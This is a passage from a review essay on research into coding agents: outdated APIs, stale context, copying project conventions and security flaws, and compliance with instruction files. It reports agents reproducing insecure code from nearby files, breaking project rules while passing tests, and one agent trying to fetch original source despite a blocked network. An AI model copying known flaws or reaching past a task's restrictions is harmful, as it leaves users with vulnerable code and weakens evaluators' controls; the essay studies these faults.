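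The gain varied widely across models. On modified functions, CodeLlama-13B went from 17 working programs to 77, which accounts for nearly half of the average gain. On new functions, the four DeepSeek-R1 models account for almost nine-tenths of the gain. The checklist also repeats what the program must contain, so the models may have benefited from clearer instructions as much as from reflection.

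### Adopting an interface without using it correctly

With documentation and reflection, the 11 models made 2,970 attempts. They wrote a working program with the new interface in 1,994 of them (67%). They adopted the change but wrote a program that didn't run in 781 (26%), four times as many as the 195 (7%) in which they failed to adopt it.

GPT-5 mini sorted the failures by cause. Of the 195 attempts that did not adopt the change, 42.1% omitted it, 16.4% used only the old interface and 12.3% mixed old and new. When the task was to use a newly added function, the model invented a function in 63% of these failures. In one omission, GPT-4o mini was asked to demonstrate NumPy's new function `unique_values` but wrote `unique_values = np.unique(array)`, which uses the new name for a variable and calls an older function. This code works, so it would be a fault only in a project that needed the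 new function.

Among the 781 programs that adopted the change but didn't run, 26.6% had wrong parameters and 16% relied on behaviour that the function doesn't have. But 47.9% failed for reasons unrelated to the change, such as syntax errors. Even some of the related failures have little to do with memory. In one, GPT-4o mini correctly called SciPy's new `cubature` function but misspelled the rule `genz-malik` as `genz-malek`.

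Ashik and colleagues emphasise the persistence of outdated patterns, but their counts support this only modestly. Even if memory caused every omission, every use of the old interface and every wrong parameter, it would account for only about 350 attempts, or 12% of the total. Failures unrelated to the change make up another 13%. To show how often the models' code fails anyway, the same models would also need to write programs for functions that hadn't changed. And since Ashik and colleagues never asked the models to answer without context, they can't tell which old interfaces each model remembered.

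A program may run but still use the new interface wrongly, as `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A).solution` does. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test, which checks that a program makes the same calls to the new function as a reference solution. On 1,670 tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had failed three times without documentation, the model passed 43.0% when it saw the function's name and parameters, and 67.2% when it saw examples of the function's use instead.

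For functions whose parameters had changed, the score was 61.2% with examples alone and 71.4% when the list of parameters was added. For entirely new functions, adding the list made almost no difference. This suggests that a model can miss what has changed in a familiar function even when an example shows it. Choosing the wrong function and passing the wrong arguments were separate kinds of error. Supplying only the function's name cut the share of tasks where the model chose the wrong function from 83.1% to 41.9%, but left wrong arguments in 19.4% of tasks. Adding the parameters reduced that share to 6.6%.

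### From announced changes to working projects

A working project's repository rarely includes a notice that a function has changed, so the model has to infer it from the surrounding code. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested models in this situation in an earlier study, *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024). They took 28,125 functions from public projects, cut each one off just before a call to a deprecated function or its replacement, and had seven models write the next line. The models used the deprecated function in 70% to 90% of the relevant completions when the original code had used it, but in only 9% to 18% when the original code had used the replacement.

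The models had probably seen both functions in training, so the surrounding code seems to have influenced which one they used. This differs from getting a model to use a function it hasn't seen, and it may be more common in practice. The rates cover only the completions that used either function, which were 9% to 23% of the total depending on the model. Wang and colleagues also checked only the function's name, so they would count `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)` as up to date. They describe this change as one that left the parameters alone, which PyTorch's warning contradicts.

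Artificial conflicts may exaggerate the problem for coding agents, which can run their code and read any errors. An agent that calls `torch.lstsq` in a version without it will get an error as soon as the call runs. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) makes a similar point about outdated commands and file paths, which cause errors that the agent can recover from. Reversed arguments are more dangerous because they may not cause an error.

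Newer models' performance still depends on the library version. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 0.358 and 0.798 on tasks for three successive versions of Qiskit, a quantum computing library. Training cut-offs alone didn't explain which versions were hard, so a low score on a recent version doesn't by itself show that outdated memory is the cause.

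### When the context is out of date

In these experiments, following the context usually counts as success, which is fair only when the context is right. A project that still runs on PyTorch 1.8 needs the old call, and a model that follows the latest documentation will break it. *Task Matters* (2025), a study of conflicts between context and memory, found that the same contradictory text can help or harm, depending on whether the task requires the text or the model's existing knowledge.

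In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of outdated context. In five Python projects, they found 17 helper functions whose parameters had changed between one commit and the next. For example, `chop_cells` in the text-formatting library Rich went from two arguments to three. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-4.1 mini each helper's current definition, its old definition, both or neither, and asked them to write a call to the helper.

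| Definition supplied | Outdated calls, Qwen | Outdated calls, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Old | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Both | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Neither | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

When given no definition, each model wrote only one correct call and no outdated ones, so the outdated calls must have come from the context. The models remembered almost nothing that could conflict with it. Copying would also explain why the current definition never led to an outdated call, which Weng and colleagues cite as evidence that the models weren't merely copying. The prompt told the models to use the supplied code and didn't mark the old definition as outdated, so it's hard to see what else they could have done. The experiment shows that an outdated search index could do a lot of damage, though 17 cases are too few to estimate precisely how much.

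Two parts of the context can also contradict each other. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, gave agents 40 small projects whose instruction files (written rules for coding agents) specified one convention while all the code used another. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and 90.1% of their choices followed the file. The Claude agent pointed out the contradiction in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. This is plainer evidence than a probe can give that a model may detect a conflict without resolving it sensibly. When Xu and Wu added a sentence giving the existing code precedence, 91.4% of the choices followed the code.

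## Whether agents copy the practices they find in existing code

Existing code is sometimes outdated or wrong, but more often it uses one of several approaches that would all work. Zhu and colleagues studied six such choices, including whether the endpoint that looks up one task should return the task's identifier as a number or as text. They ran four coding agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Each condition had 15 sessions, each starting from a fresh copy of the repository, for a total of 5,625 trials. Hidden tests that accepted either option checked that the new code worked, and a separate program recorded which option the agent had chosen.

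The study examines the possible sources of an answer one at a time. In the first stage, the repository contains no relevant examples, so the agents rely on their default preferences. In the second, the researchers edit the existing endpoints to measure the effect of precedent. In the third, they add a written rule or a code example that contradicts the existing endpoints.

### The default choices

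Without examples, all four agents returned the identifier as a number in all 15 sessions. Their other choices were almost as uniform, and 359 of the 360 trials in this stage went the same way. The agents named fields in the style of `project_id`, returned the record without an outer wrapper, and wrote `completed` rather than `is_completed`. They built error responses inside the handler and looked up priority labels in a dictionary. Zhu and colleagues point out that each of these is the most direct approach in Python with Flask, the application's web framework.

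The repository still had some influence in this stage because it defined what a task is in the application. An agent that returns `task.id` as stored will return a number, while returning text requires a conversion that nothing in the assignment calls for. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the result as a preference on this assignment when there are no similar endpoints, not as what the models would write with no project at all.

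### Rewriting the existing endpoints

In the second stage, the application has six endpoints, each in its own file. Three create, update and list tasks, and the other three handle projects, which Zhu and colleagues call the sibling resource. The table gives the number of sessions, out of 15, in which each agent returned the identifier as text.

| Existing endpoints that return text | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
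|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the six | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One task endpoint | 10 | 2 (of 14) | 0 | 1 |
| Two task endpoints | 12 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| All three task endpoints | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| All three project endpoints | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

When all six endpoints returned text, the agents abandoned numbers completely. Across the six choices, they followed a repository that uniformly contradicted their default in 359 of 360 trials. (The count matches the one from the first stage by coincidence.)

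Repositories with mixed practices show which examples matter. The next table counts how often the four agents combined adopted the alternative when it appeared only in the files listed. Each cell is out of 60 trials, except the first in the identifier row, which is out of 59.

| Choice | Alternative | One task file | Two task files | Three task files | Three project files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
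| Identifier | Text | 13 | 49 | 60 | 0 |
| Field names | `projectId` style | 7 | 36 | 60 | 0 |
| Response | Outer wrapper | 0 | 4 | 47 | 0 |
| True-or-false fields | `is_` prefix | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Errors | Central error handler | 27 | 42 | 60 | 6 |
| Priority labels | Dictionary | 27 | 43 | 60 | 7 |
| Total | | 74 (21%) | 175 (49%) | 347 (96%) | 13 (4%) |

Adoption reached 96% with three task files but only 4% with three project files. Sonnet followed the task files even though the project files were also in its context. This was true in all 45 of its identifier trials with text in at least one project file, and Sonnet discussed the conflicting formats in 22 of the transcripts. The project files did increase adoption when they agreed with the task files. Sonnet used the outer wrapper in 8 of 15 sessions when only the task files had it, and in all 15 when the project files had it too.

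Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the task files are closer to the new endpoint in both subject and repository location, so the experiment can't show which kind of closeness matters. A human programmer would probably make the same choice, since a program that reads tasks will be written for one format across all task endpoints.

The row for priority labels differs from the others because the alternative, a dictionary, is also the agents' default. When the three task files used a chain of `if` statements, the agents used a dictionary in only 7 of 60 trials, even though their own preference and all three project files favoured it. Local precedent therefore had more influence than the other two combined.

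### The influence of one file

The results depend on which files contain the examples as well as on how many examples there are. Zhu and colleagues kept the number fixed and moved the examples between the three task files. When only one file returned text, Sonnet copied it in 1 of 15 sessions if it was the file for creating tasks, 3 if it was the one for updating them, and 10 if it was the one for listing them. GPT-6 Sol never copied a single file in this experiment. When two files returned text, it did the same in none of 15 sessions if they were the create and update files, and in all 15 if they were the update and list files.

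The position of an example could matter more than the number of examples. For field names, Sonnet followed one example in the list file in 11 of 15 sessions but never followed two examples in the other files. Position had no clear effect in the one choice that the researchers tested with Opus.

Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the list file is so influential. One plausible reason is that listing tasks and looking up a single task both read data and return it, while the other two endpoints change data. If so, the agents are following the most similar operation rather than the most common practice. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers never moved the listing code to another file or asked for a new endpoint that changes data.

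### What an isolated test would have recorded

An isolated test resembles the first stage more than the second. It would have shown that four leading agents return identifiers as numbers, but almost nothing about what they do in a project that uses text. The same applies to broader preferences. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), by Twist, Harman and colleagues, found that eight models often used popular libraries such as NumPy where the task didn't need them, in up to 45% of cases. The models also chose Python for 58% of new projects that needed high performance, and never chose Rust. These preferences matter when someone starts a project from nothing, but they may not predict which library the same models would use in an established project.

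An isolated test also cannot show how easily a preference changes. In the first stage, the agents were unanimous about both identifiers and wrappers, with 60 of 60 trials each. Two contrary task files then changed the identifier in 49 trials but the wrapper in only 4, a difference the first-stage results gave no reason to expect.

### Rules and examples

In the third stage, all six existing endpoints returned numbers, but the researchers wanted text. They tested Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol on this choice and on the response wrapper. The agents received no guidance, a written rule, a code example, or both. The table shows how many of 15 trials produced code that passed its tests and used the option the researchers wanted.

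| Guidance | Text identifier, Sonnet 4.6 | Text identifier, GPT-6 Sol | Wrapper, Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapper, GPT-6 Sol | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 59 |
| Example | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 | 38 |
| Rule and example | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 |

GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time, so examples had a weak effect overall only because Sonnet did not always follow them. For identifiers, this reverses the second stage, where Sonnet often copied a single task file and GPT-6 Sol hardly ever did. Sonnet seems to give more weight to an example already in the project than to one supplied with the task.

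Zhu and colleagues conclude that new intentions must be stated, not just demonstrated. But their rule both described the desired format and gave it priority over the existing code. The example came with no such statement, so an agent had to guess whether it should override six existing endpoints. Xu and Wu reversed most of their agents' choices with one sentence about priority, so stating the priority may have mattered more than using words instead of code. Testing an example with the instruction "do it this way even though the existing endpoints don't" would settle the question.

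Whether the rule appeared in the task or in the project's instruction file made no detectable difference, since both versions succeeded in 60 of 60 trials. These results are still consistent with a true difference of up to about 6 percentage points in either direction. Such near-perfect compliance also depends on a simple rule and a small task. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports mean compliance of only 59.8% with written instructions in agents' commits to public repositories.

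### Four public projects

The purpose-built application is small and uses only Python, so Zhu and colleagues repeated parts of the study in four open-source web projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They rewrote the existing handlers to use one practice or the other, then asked for a new endpoint.

In all 945 trials that worked and that the program could classify, the agents' error handling followed the handlers for the resource they were extending. Changing the sibling resource had no effect.

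Agents copied the response wrapper less consistently. They added one in 148 of 210 trials (70%) when the local handlers had one, and in none of 207 trials when the local handlers had none. Zhu and colleagues report that agents followed local precedent in 85% of all these trials. That figure includes the trials where the local handlers had no wrapper, and there the agents' default in the Flask application would have given the same result. The 70% figure is therefore the better measure of how far precedent can change a choice.

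GPT-6 Sol copied the wrapper in 94 of 105 trials and Sonnet in 54. Sonnet's result varied widely by project, for reasons that are unclear. It copied the wrapper in all 45 trials across two projects, in 9 of 30 in a third, and never in the Go project. A rule in the instruction file had a much more consistent effect. Agents wrote working code with a wrapper in 117 of 120 trials with the rule, compared with none without it.

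Memory can't account for the main findings. The purpose-built application was not in any model's training data, and in the public projects the agents' choices changed when the researchers rewrote the handlers. Memory of the original code might explain some of the cases where Sonnet didn't copy the wrapper. One could check this by comparing its choices with the format each project used before the rewriting.

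### Whether the prompt asked for copying

The prompt in the second stage told agents to follow the project's existing conventions, so the result of 359 of 360 may be partly due to that instruction as well as to the existing code. Zhu and colleagues report no control without the instruction. The third-stage trials without guidance can't serve as one, because the existing endpoints there returned numbers, and the agents would have returned numbers anyway.

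The sentence might inflate the overall level of copying, but it can't explain every result. It stayed the same when the researchers moved text identifiers from the project files to the task files, so it can't be the reason the task files had so much more influence. It also doesn't specify which convention an agent should follow when the files disagree.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy security flaws, with and without an instruction to follow the repository's structure and style. They removed a piece of code from a C or C++ project and asked an agent to write it again. They made similar code elsewhere in the project secure in one version and insecure in the other, and kept the task the same in both.

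With no instruction about existing code, the share of secure solutions was 25 to 49 points lower in the insecure version, depending on the agent. With the instruction to follow the project's style, it was 39 to 55 points lower. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which both studies tested, the difference grew from 49 points to 55, so most of its copying in this experiment happened without prompting. Copying an identifier format, unlike copying a security flaw, does no harm, so agents would probably be at least as willing to do it unprompted. The instruction probably raised the figures of Zhu and colleagues somewhat without creating the effect.

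### Flawed code as a template

One of Sun and colleagues' tasks comes from OpenSC, a smart card library. The missing code has to add two bytes to a file path stored in a fixed-size array. If the path already fills the array, the two bytes land outside it and corrupt the program's memory. A nearby file does the same job for another brand of card. The secure version of that file first checks the length with `if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)` and stops if the path is too long, while the insecure version omits the check.

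GPT-5.6 Sol found the nearby file in both versions and copied its code into the gap. The copy included the check in the secure project, where the program did not crash on an input designed to crash it, but not in the insecure project, where the program crashed. In the secure run, the agent wrote that it was applying the existing block verbatim. A secure result of this kind is poor evidence that the agent knows what the check is for.

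Overall, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure solutions in 91% of attempts in the secure projects and 42% in the insecure ones. The average gap across five agents, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 points. The study has only 20 pairs of tasks, and each agent attempted each version five times, but a difference this large and consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the result applies to places where the project contains a close match for the missing code. Fewer than a third of the places Sun and colleagues considered had such a match, and they chose tasks only from those.

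The gap also doesn't show how much harm the insecure code did, because secure code can help. If *S*₊ is the share of secure, working solutions beside secure code, *S*₋ the share beside insecure code, and *S*₀ the share with no similar code at all, then

*S*₊ − *S*₋ = (*S*₊ − *S*₀) + (*S*₀ − *S*₋),

where the first bracket is the benefit of good examples and the second the harm of bad ones. The C and C++ tasks have no *S*₀, since nobody can write the missing code without the rest of the project.

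Sun and colleagues asked three agents to write 96 small web services, either alone or in a folder with up to five unrelated services. The share of new services that were secure and worked rose by 4.4 percentage points on average when the existing services were secure, and fell by 3.4 when they were insecure. For a single agent, a change of 2 to 5 points could be chance, since there were only 96 tasks with three attempts each. But all three agents changed in the same direction, and when the prompt asked them to follow the existing style, the effects were larger with five existing services than with one.

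Because these changes are small, a benchmark that asks for a standalone service gives a fair idea of how secure the same service would be beside unrelated ones. It predicts security much less well when the agent has to extend code that already contains a similar operation.

Memory of the original code seems to have done little to stop agents from copying insecure code. The C and C++ projects are public, and GLM 5.3, the only agent whose reasoning the researchers could read, mentioned recalling the original code in 64% of its reasoning records. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its attempts but failed because the researchers had blocked the network. Both agents still copied insecure code. It is unclear whether GLM recalled the version from before or after the developers fixed the flaw.

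### From Codex to current agents

An earlier code model, OpenAI's Codex, behaved similarly in 2021. It wrote worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs, such as an off-by-one error, than when the code in the prompt was correct. The gap was larger in larger models, and telling the model to write correct code helped only a little. Its developers thought that a model trained to continue text would follow buggy code with more buggy code, even if it could do better.

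One result from Sun and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation well for current agents. In some trials, the neighbouring services had kinds of flaw that the new service couldn't have, such as database flaws beside a service with no database. If the agents were matching the general quality of the surrounding code, these flaws should have made their own code less secure, but the changes were small and went in both directions. When the researchers put only one kind of flaw in the neighbours, mainly that kind became more common in the new code. Current agents therefore appear to use particular pieces of code as templates.

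Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment, which the computer ignores. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that programming assistants can still copy defects from such code. They took 1,000 public Python files with a known defect, removed the defective lines, and put them back as a comment near the gap. They then asked GitHub Copilot and Cursor to fill the gap using GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both much older than the models above. With Claude, Copilot reproduced the defect in 416 files without the comment and in up to 658 with it. Harmless commented-out code had a smaller effect.

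Position also mattered in Copilot, where a comment below the gap usually increased the number of defects by around half, while one above it added about a tenth. Cursor showed no such pattern with the same two models, so the cause is probably the way Copilot assembles the prompt. Because the surrounding software can produce placement effects, they don't necessarily reflect a model's judgement of what is relevant.

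The defects also increased when Huang and colleagues deleted the second half of the comment. They conclude that the assistants reason their way to the complete defect and don't simply copy it. But the files come from popular public repositories, so half of a defective line could also cue a model to recall the rest from memory. The researchers used only files updated after December 2022, but both models came out in 2024 and could have trained on them. Repeating the test with defects planted in new, private files would distinguish between the two explanations.

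### Imitating a pattern and judging it

Copying a project's practices is a useful skill. Making a new endpoint return text when all the others do, for example, will prevent a bug. A model that finds the relevant file and matches it is using the repository, since parametric knowledge alone wouldn't be enough. But Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose options that are equally good, so copying was never a mistake, and their experiment can't show whether an agent would decline to copy something it shouldn't.

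The agents that Sun and colleagues tested mostly knew enough to avoid copying the flaws. For the C and C++ solutions that had failed, the researchers asked three of the agents, in separate copies of the conversation, whether the code contained any bugs and why they had written it that way. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of the reviews. In 76.5% of the explanations, they said they had followed code elsewhere in the project that had a similar flaw. An explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused a choice, but the experiment had already shown that changing the other code changes the outcome.

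The review figure needs more caution because asking about bugs hints that there may be one. Sun and colleagues also report no reviews of secure solutions, which would show how often the agents raise false alarms. When the agents were not asked about bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in 11.8% of its final messages and Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three never did.

Warning an agent not to bring in bugs from existing code tests its judgement more directly. An agent that weighs each pattern on its merits should then stop copying insecure code but go on copying secure code. In the web-service tasks, the warning reduced the harm from insecure neighbouring code, compared with the instruction to follow that code's style. But it also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code in all three agents, because they had become less inclined to copy anything.

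A general reminder to follow security practices raised scores, but they remained lower beside insecure code than beside secure code. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on the C and C++ tasks when the existing code was secure and 68% when it was insecure. An instruction to ignore commented-out code removed at most 21.84% of the defects.

Agents do judge whether code is relevant. They prefer the task files to the project files, and they rarely pick up flaws unrelated to the task. But they don't seem to check reliably whether relevant code is good before they copy it. A test of this would need projects in which some precedents deserve copying and others don't, with enough information in the repository to tell them apart. The score would have to count both kinds, since with equal numbers of each, an agent that copied everything or nothing would get half of them right.

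### Rewriting code that already exists

An agent can also imitate a project's code closely and still use it badly, because it is often better to call existing code than to write something similar. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents 75 five-step programming jobs in existing Python libraries. The agent's code stayed in the project from one step to the next. A reference solution determined which existing functions the agent should call.

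From the second step on, the prompt listed the functions the agent had written earlier and encouraged it to use them. The eight combinations of model and scaffold opened at least 98.9% of the relevant functions but called only 67.0% to 86.4% of them. The average call rate fell from 83.9% to 69.1% over a job. Giving the agents the full source code of their earlier functions barely helped, so the problem wasn't a lack of information.

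Ma and colleagues count an existing function as duplicated if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the existing one calls. By the fifth step, 50.8% of the jobs contained at least one duplicate, compared with 13.8% after the first, while the share of tests passed hardly changed. A constant rate of duplication would produce a similar increase, because a job stays in the count once it has a duplicate. A 13.8% chance at each step would give 1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵, or about 52%, after five steps. The falling rate of calls is better evidence that agents reuse less of their own code as a job goes on. But that rate depends on the reference solutions, which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, and a good programmer might sometimes have a reason not to call one of the expected functions.

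## What written project rules add

Developers can also write a project's practices down instead of leaving agents to find them in the code. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* explains that Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot automatically load an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` at the start of a session. The model therefore has the project's rules in its context before it opens any code. The files in that study have a median length of 638 words. Developers write some of these files themselves and generate others with a command such as `/init`, which creates one from an existing repository, according to heise online's *AGENTS.md*.

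An instruction file can make a model seem to have learned a project's practice when it is only following the file. Researchers can check for this by running the same task with the file, without it, and with the relevant rule in the file reversed.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that agents return identifiers as text in 90% of runs without the file, because the existing endpoints do, and in 95% of runs with a file that asks for text. If they return text in only 10% of runs when the file asks for numbers, they follow the file almost completely, and the 5-point difference is small because the original rule was redundant.

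In the run meant to exclude `AGENTS.md`, an agent may still find the file while exploring the project. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) deleted it from the project folder in every condition, so the agent could get the guidance only by the route under test, such as the full text in the prompt or a hint about where to look.

### Effects on success and cost

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help agents resolve issues. They used SWE-bench tasks with files written by a model, and new issues from repositories whose developers had written a file of their own. The agents included Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, according to Saravia (2026), in *Does AGENTS.md Actually Help Coding Agents?*

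Compared with no file, success was slightly lower with the model-written files and slightly higher with the developer-written ones, and costs rose by about 20%. One of the researchers' summaries says that the files generally reduce success, while the list of contributions in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* says only that they don't significantly improve it. The more cautious wording is safer to rely on, since both effects were small and went in opposite directions.

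The agents generally followed the instructions in the files. They tested more, explored more of the project, and used tools far more often when the file named them. This extra work probably explains much of the cost. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder, and they recommend keeping human-written files to a minimum. InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* (2026) reports that they advise limiting the file to details an agent can't infer, such as a custom build command.

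The evidence is mixed on whether written rules save agents time and tokens. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* cites results from Lulla and colleagues, who found that agents with an `AGENTS.md` file took 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens. The effect may well depend on what the file contains, since naming the right test command saves an agent from searching for it, while demanding extra checks adds work.

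None of this shows whether the files changed how well the code fitted the project. An agent might follow every naming rule in a file and still resolve the same number of issues as it would without the file.

### Rules that leave a trace in commits

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* compares the rules in instruction files with the code that agents later committed. It covers 621 versions of such files and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, from 268 public repositories.

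Most instructions could not be checked this way. A language model extracted 14,902 candidates and judged 8,726 of them to be explicit instructions to take a concrete action. Some of these actions, such as running a linter (a tool that checks code for common faults), leave no trace in a commit. Another model wrote programs to test whether commits complied with the 6,552 instructions that should leave a trace. The researchers accepted a program only if it passed at least two test cases and its results largely matched those of another, independently written program. This left 4,123 rules, but only 2,053 of them applied to any commit in the collection.

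On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits where it applied. They always followed 54.4% of the rules, never followed 37.3%, and followed the rest some of the time. Part of this split arises because half of the rules had three or fewer relevant commits. But even among rules with at least five, agents followed 86.2% either always or never.

Faulty checking programs may explain some of the rest. One of the researchers inspected 94 of the programs and found that 27 did not test what the rule required. The most common fault was treating an example in the instruction file as the rule, for instance by requiring one particular filename. Such a program will reject nearly every commit, so some of the rules that agents "never" followed were probably checked incorrectly. Other errors raise the score, because many of the programs report compliance when a commit contains nothing relevant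 to the rule.

Rules about implementation did better than rules about testing (63.6% versus 49.2%). This was the only difference between categories that remained when the researchers excluded rules with few commits.

Every project in the study already had the rule, so these rates have no baseline. An agent that names JavaScript functions in `camelCase` may be following the file, copying the surrounding code, or doing what it does in any project. Broken rules are more informative, if the check is sound, because they show that having the rule in the context wasn't enough.

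### Rules extracted from documents and code

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, supplied the missing comparison. Their tool, RepoNorm, uses a language model to collect a project's rules before anyone gives an agent a task. It records each one as

*n* = (*r*, *s*, *c*, *e*),

where *r* is the required behaviour, *s* the files it covers, *c* the condition under which it applies and *e* any exception. For the sentence "For new tests, use pytest", *r* is using pytest, *s* is the `tests/` folder and *c* is that the agent is adding a test. There is no exception.

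Unwritten rules take more work. Jinja, a text-templating library, has filters called `first` and `random` that pick one item from a list. Both return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. From these two, the model might propose that every filter reducing a list to a single value does the same. RepoNorm then has it check the other filters. `sum` normally returns zero for an empty list and `join` returns empty text, so the proposed rule is too broad. The model narrows it to filters that select an item and checks again. These also include `last`, `min` and `max`, but `min` and `max` share a helper function, so they don't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

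In a further stage, RepoNorm searches for counterexamples to the rules and, where necessary, consults the project's history. It gives agents only the rules that pass, in text files arranged by the part of the project they cover.

He and colleagues tested three models on 121 tasks from six Python projects. They separately listed 160 rules, without looking at RepoNorm's output, and wrote automatic checks for them. If a solution passes *P* checks and fails *F*, its compliance is *P*/(*P* + *F*), and the score is the average over all tasks.

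Each model worked under three separate conditions: no added guidance, documentation generated by a tool called CodeWiki, and RepoNorm's rules. The comparison didn't include an ordinary instruction file. CodeWiki's documentation is the nearest substitute, but it mainly explains how the code works, not what contributors must do. The table gives compliance in percent. Contribution rules concern tests, documentation, changelogs, style and type annotations, while behavioural rules concern what the code does and how other code can use it. "Unstated" rules are those of either kind that the task description didn't mention.

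| Model | Rules | No added guidance | CodeWiki | RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Contribution | 33.8 | 34.8 | 49.2 |
| | Behavioural | 96.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| | Unstated | 52.1 | 52.4 | 61.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Contribution | 32.2 | 29.3 | 43.4 |
| | Behavioural | 94.8 | 93.0 | 93.8 |
| | Unstated | 50.1 | 48.5 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Contribution | 25.3 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
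| | Behavioural | 87.6 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| | Unstated | 43.4 | 42.8 | 49.7 |

Without added guidance, the models complied with about half of the unstated rules, which they must have got from the repository, from memory or from their ordinary habits. RepoNorm raised compliance by 6 to 9 percentage points, and by 8 to 15 points for contribution rules (the abstract's 32% to 45% is the relative increase). CodeWiki's documentation made little difference, so extra text about the project isn't enough to explain the gain. Stating the rules as rules seems to matter, although He and colleagues didn't test which features of RepoNorm's files were responsible.

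These gains probably understate how much telling a model the rules can help, because RepoNorm's files fully covered only 35 of the 160 rules and partly covered another 28. The agents also used about a third more tokens with the guidance than without it.

Agents working on their own can miss project rules, as one Jinja task shows. Qwen had to add an option to the `groupby` filter to control case sensitivity. It changed the code, wrote tests and updated the function's description, and its patch passed all 171 functional checks. But it didn't add a changelog entry to `CHANGES.rst`, which the project's contribution guide requires. The guide was in the repository, so Qwen either didn't find the rule or didn't apply it.

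A task in Tiktoken, which splits text into tokens, involved a rule visible only in the code. Some malformed characters make its encoder fail, so the existing function catches the error, repairs the text and tries again. DeepSeek added an option to encode text in chunks. It kept the repair step for ordinary encoding, but its code for chunks called the encoder without that step. The patch passed all 18 functional checks. An agent can evidently overlook a precedent even in the function it is extending.

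### Passing the tests and breaking the rules

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, measured such failures across SWE-bench Verified. Their benchmark, SWE-CC, takes 823 mandatory rules from the 12 projects' documentation and pairs each rule with a program that checks it. The agent has to resolve the issue and prepare the change as a contributor would, with a commit message and a pull request description. The checks cover both the finished work and the commands the agent ran.

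In one Django task, an agent fixed the bug and added a test containing `self.assertTrue(all(...))`. The patch passed the full test suite, but under Django's guidelines, contributors should test for true and false with `assertIs(x, True)` or `assertIs(x, False)`. Such a rule exists because `assertTrue` accepts anything Python treats as true, such as the number 1, while `assertIs(x, True)` accepts only `True` itself. Here `all` always returns `True` or `False`, so both assertions give the same result and running the code could not reveal the violation.

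Dang and colleagues ran every task in two ways. Both prompts told the agent to read the project's rules, but one gave a web address for them and the other pointed to a local file. The table gives results in percent for mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Retrieved rules from the address | Compliance, address only | Compliance, local file | Pass rate, address only | Pass rate, local file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
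| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.2 | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.4 | 53.9 | 65.3 | 80.2 | 81.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.6 | 61.3 | 67.7 | 93.4 | 92.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.2 | 55.9 | 56.9 | 74.6 | 74.0 |

Across both scaffolds in the study, agents with only the address broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. About half of the violations in successful runs happened during the work, such as committing without running the tests, so inspecting the finished patch would miss them.

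Gemini and Kimi almost never retrieved the rules from the address, so their results in that condition roughly show what they do when nobody mentions the rules, although neither condition was designed to test this. Gemini still complied with 53.9% of the rules. With the local file, which it opened in every run, compliance rose by 11.4 points. Kimi gained only 1 point, but it opened the file in just 42.6% of runs. In OpenHands, the other scaffold, Kimi opened the file in 91.4% of runs and gained 5.2 points. Its small gain therefore seems to be partly because it often didn't read the rules, and not only because it didn't follow them.

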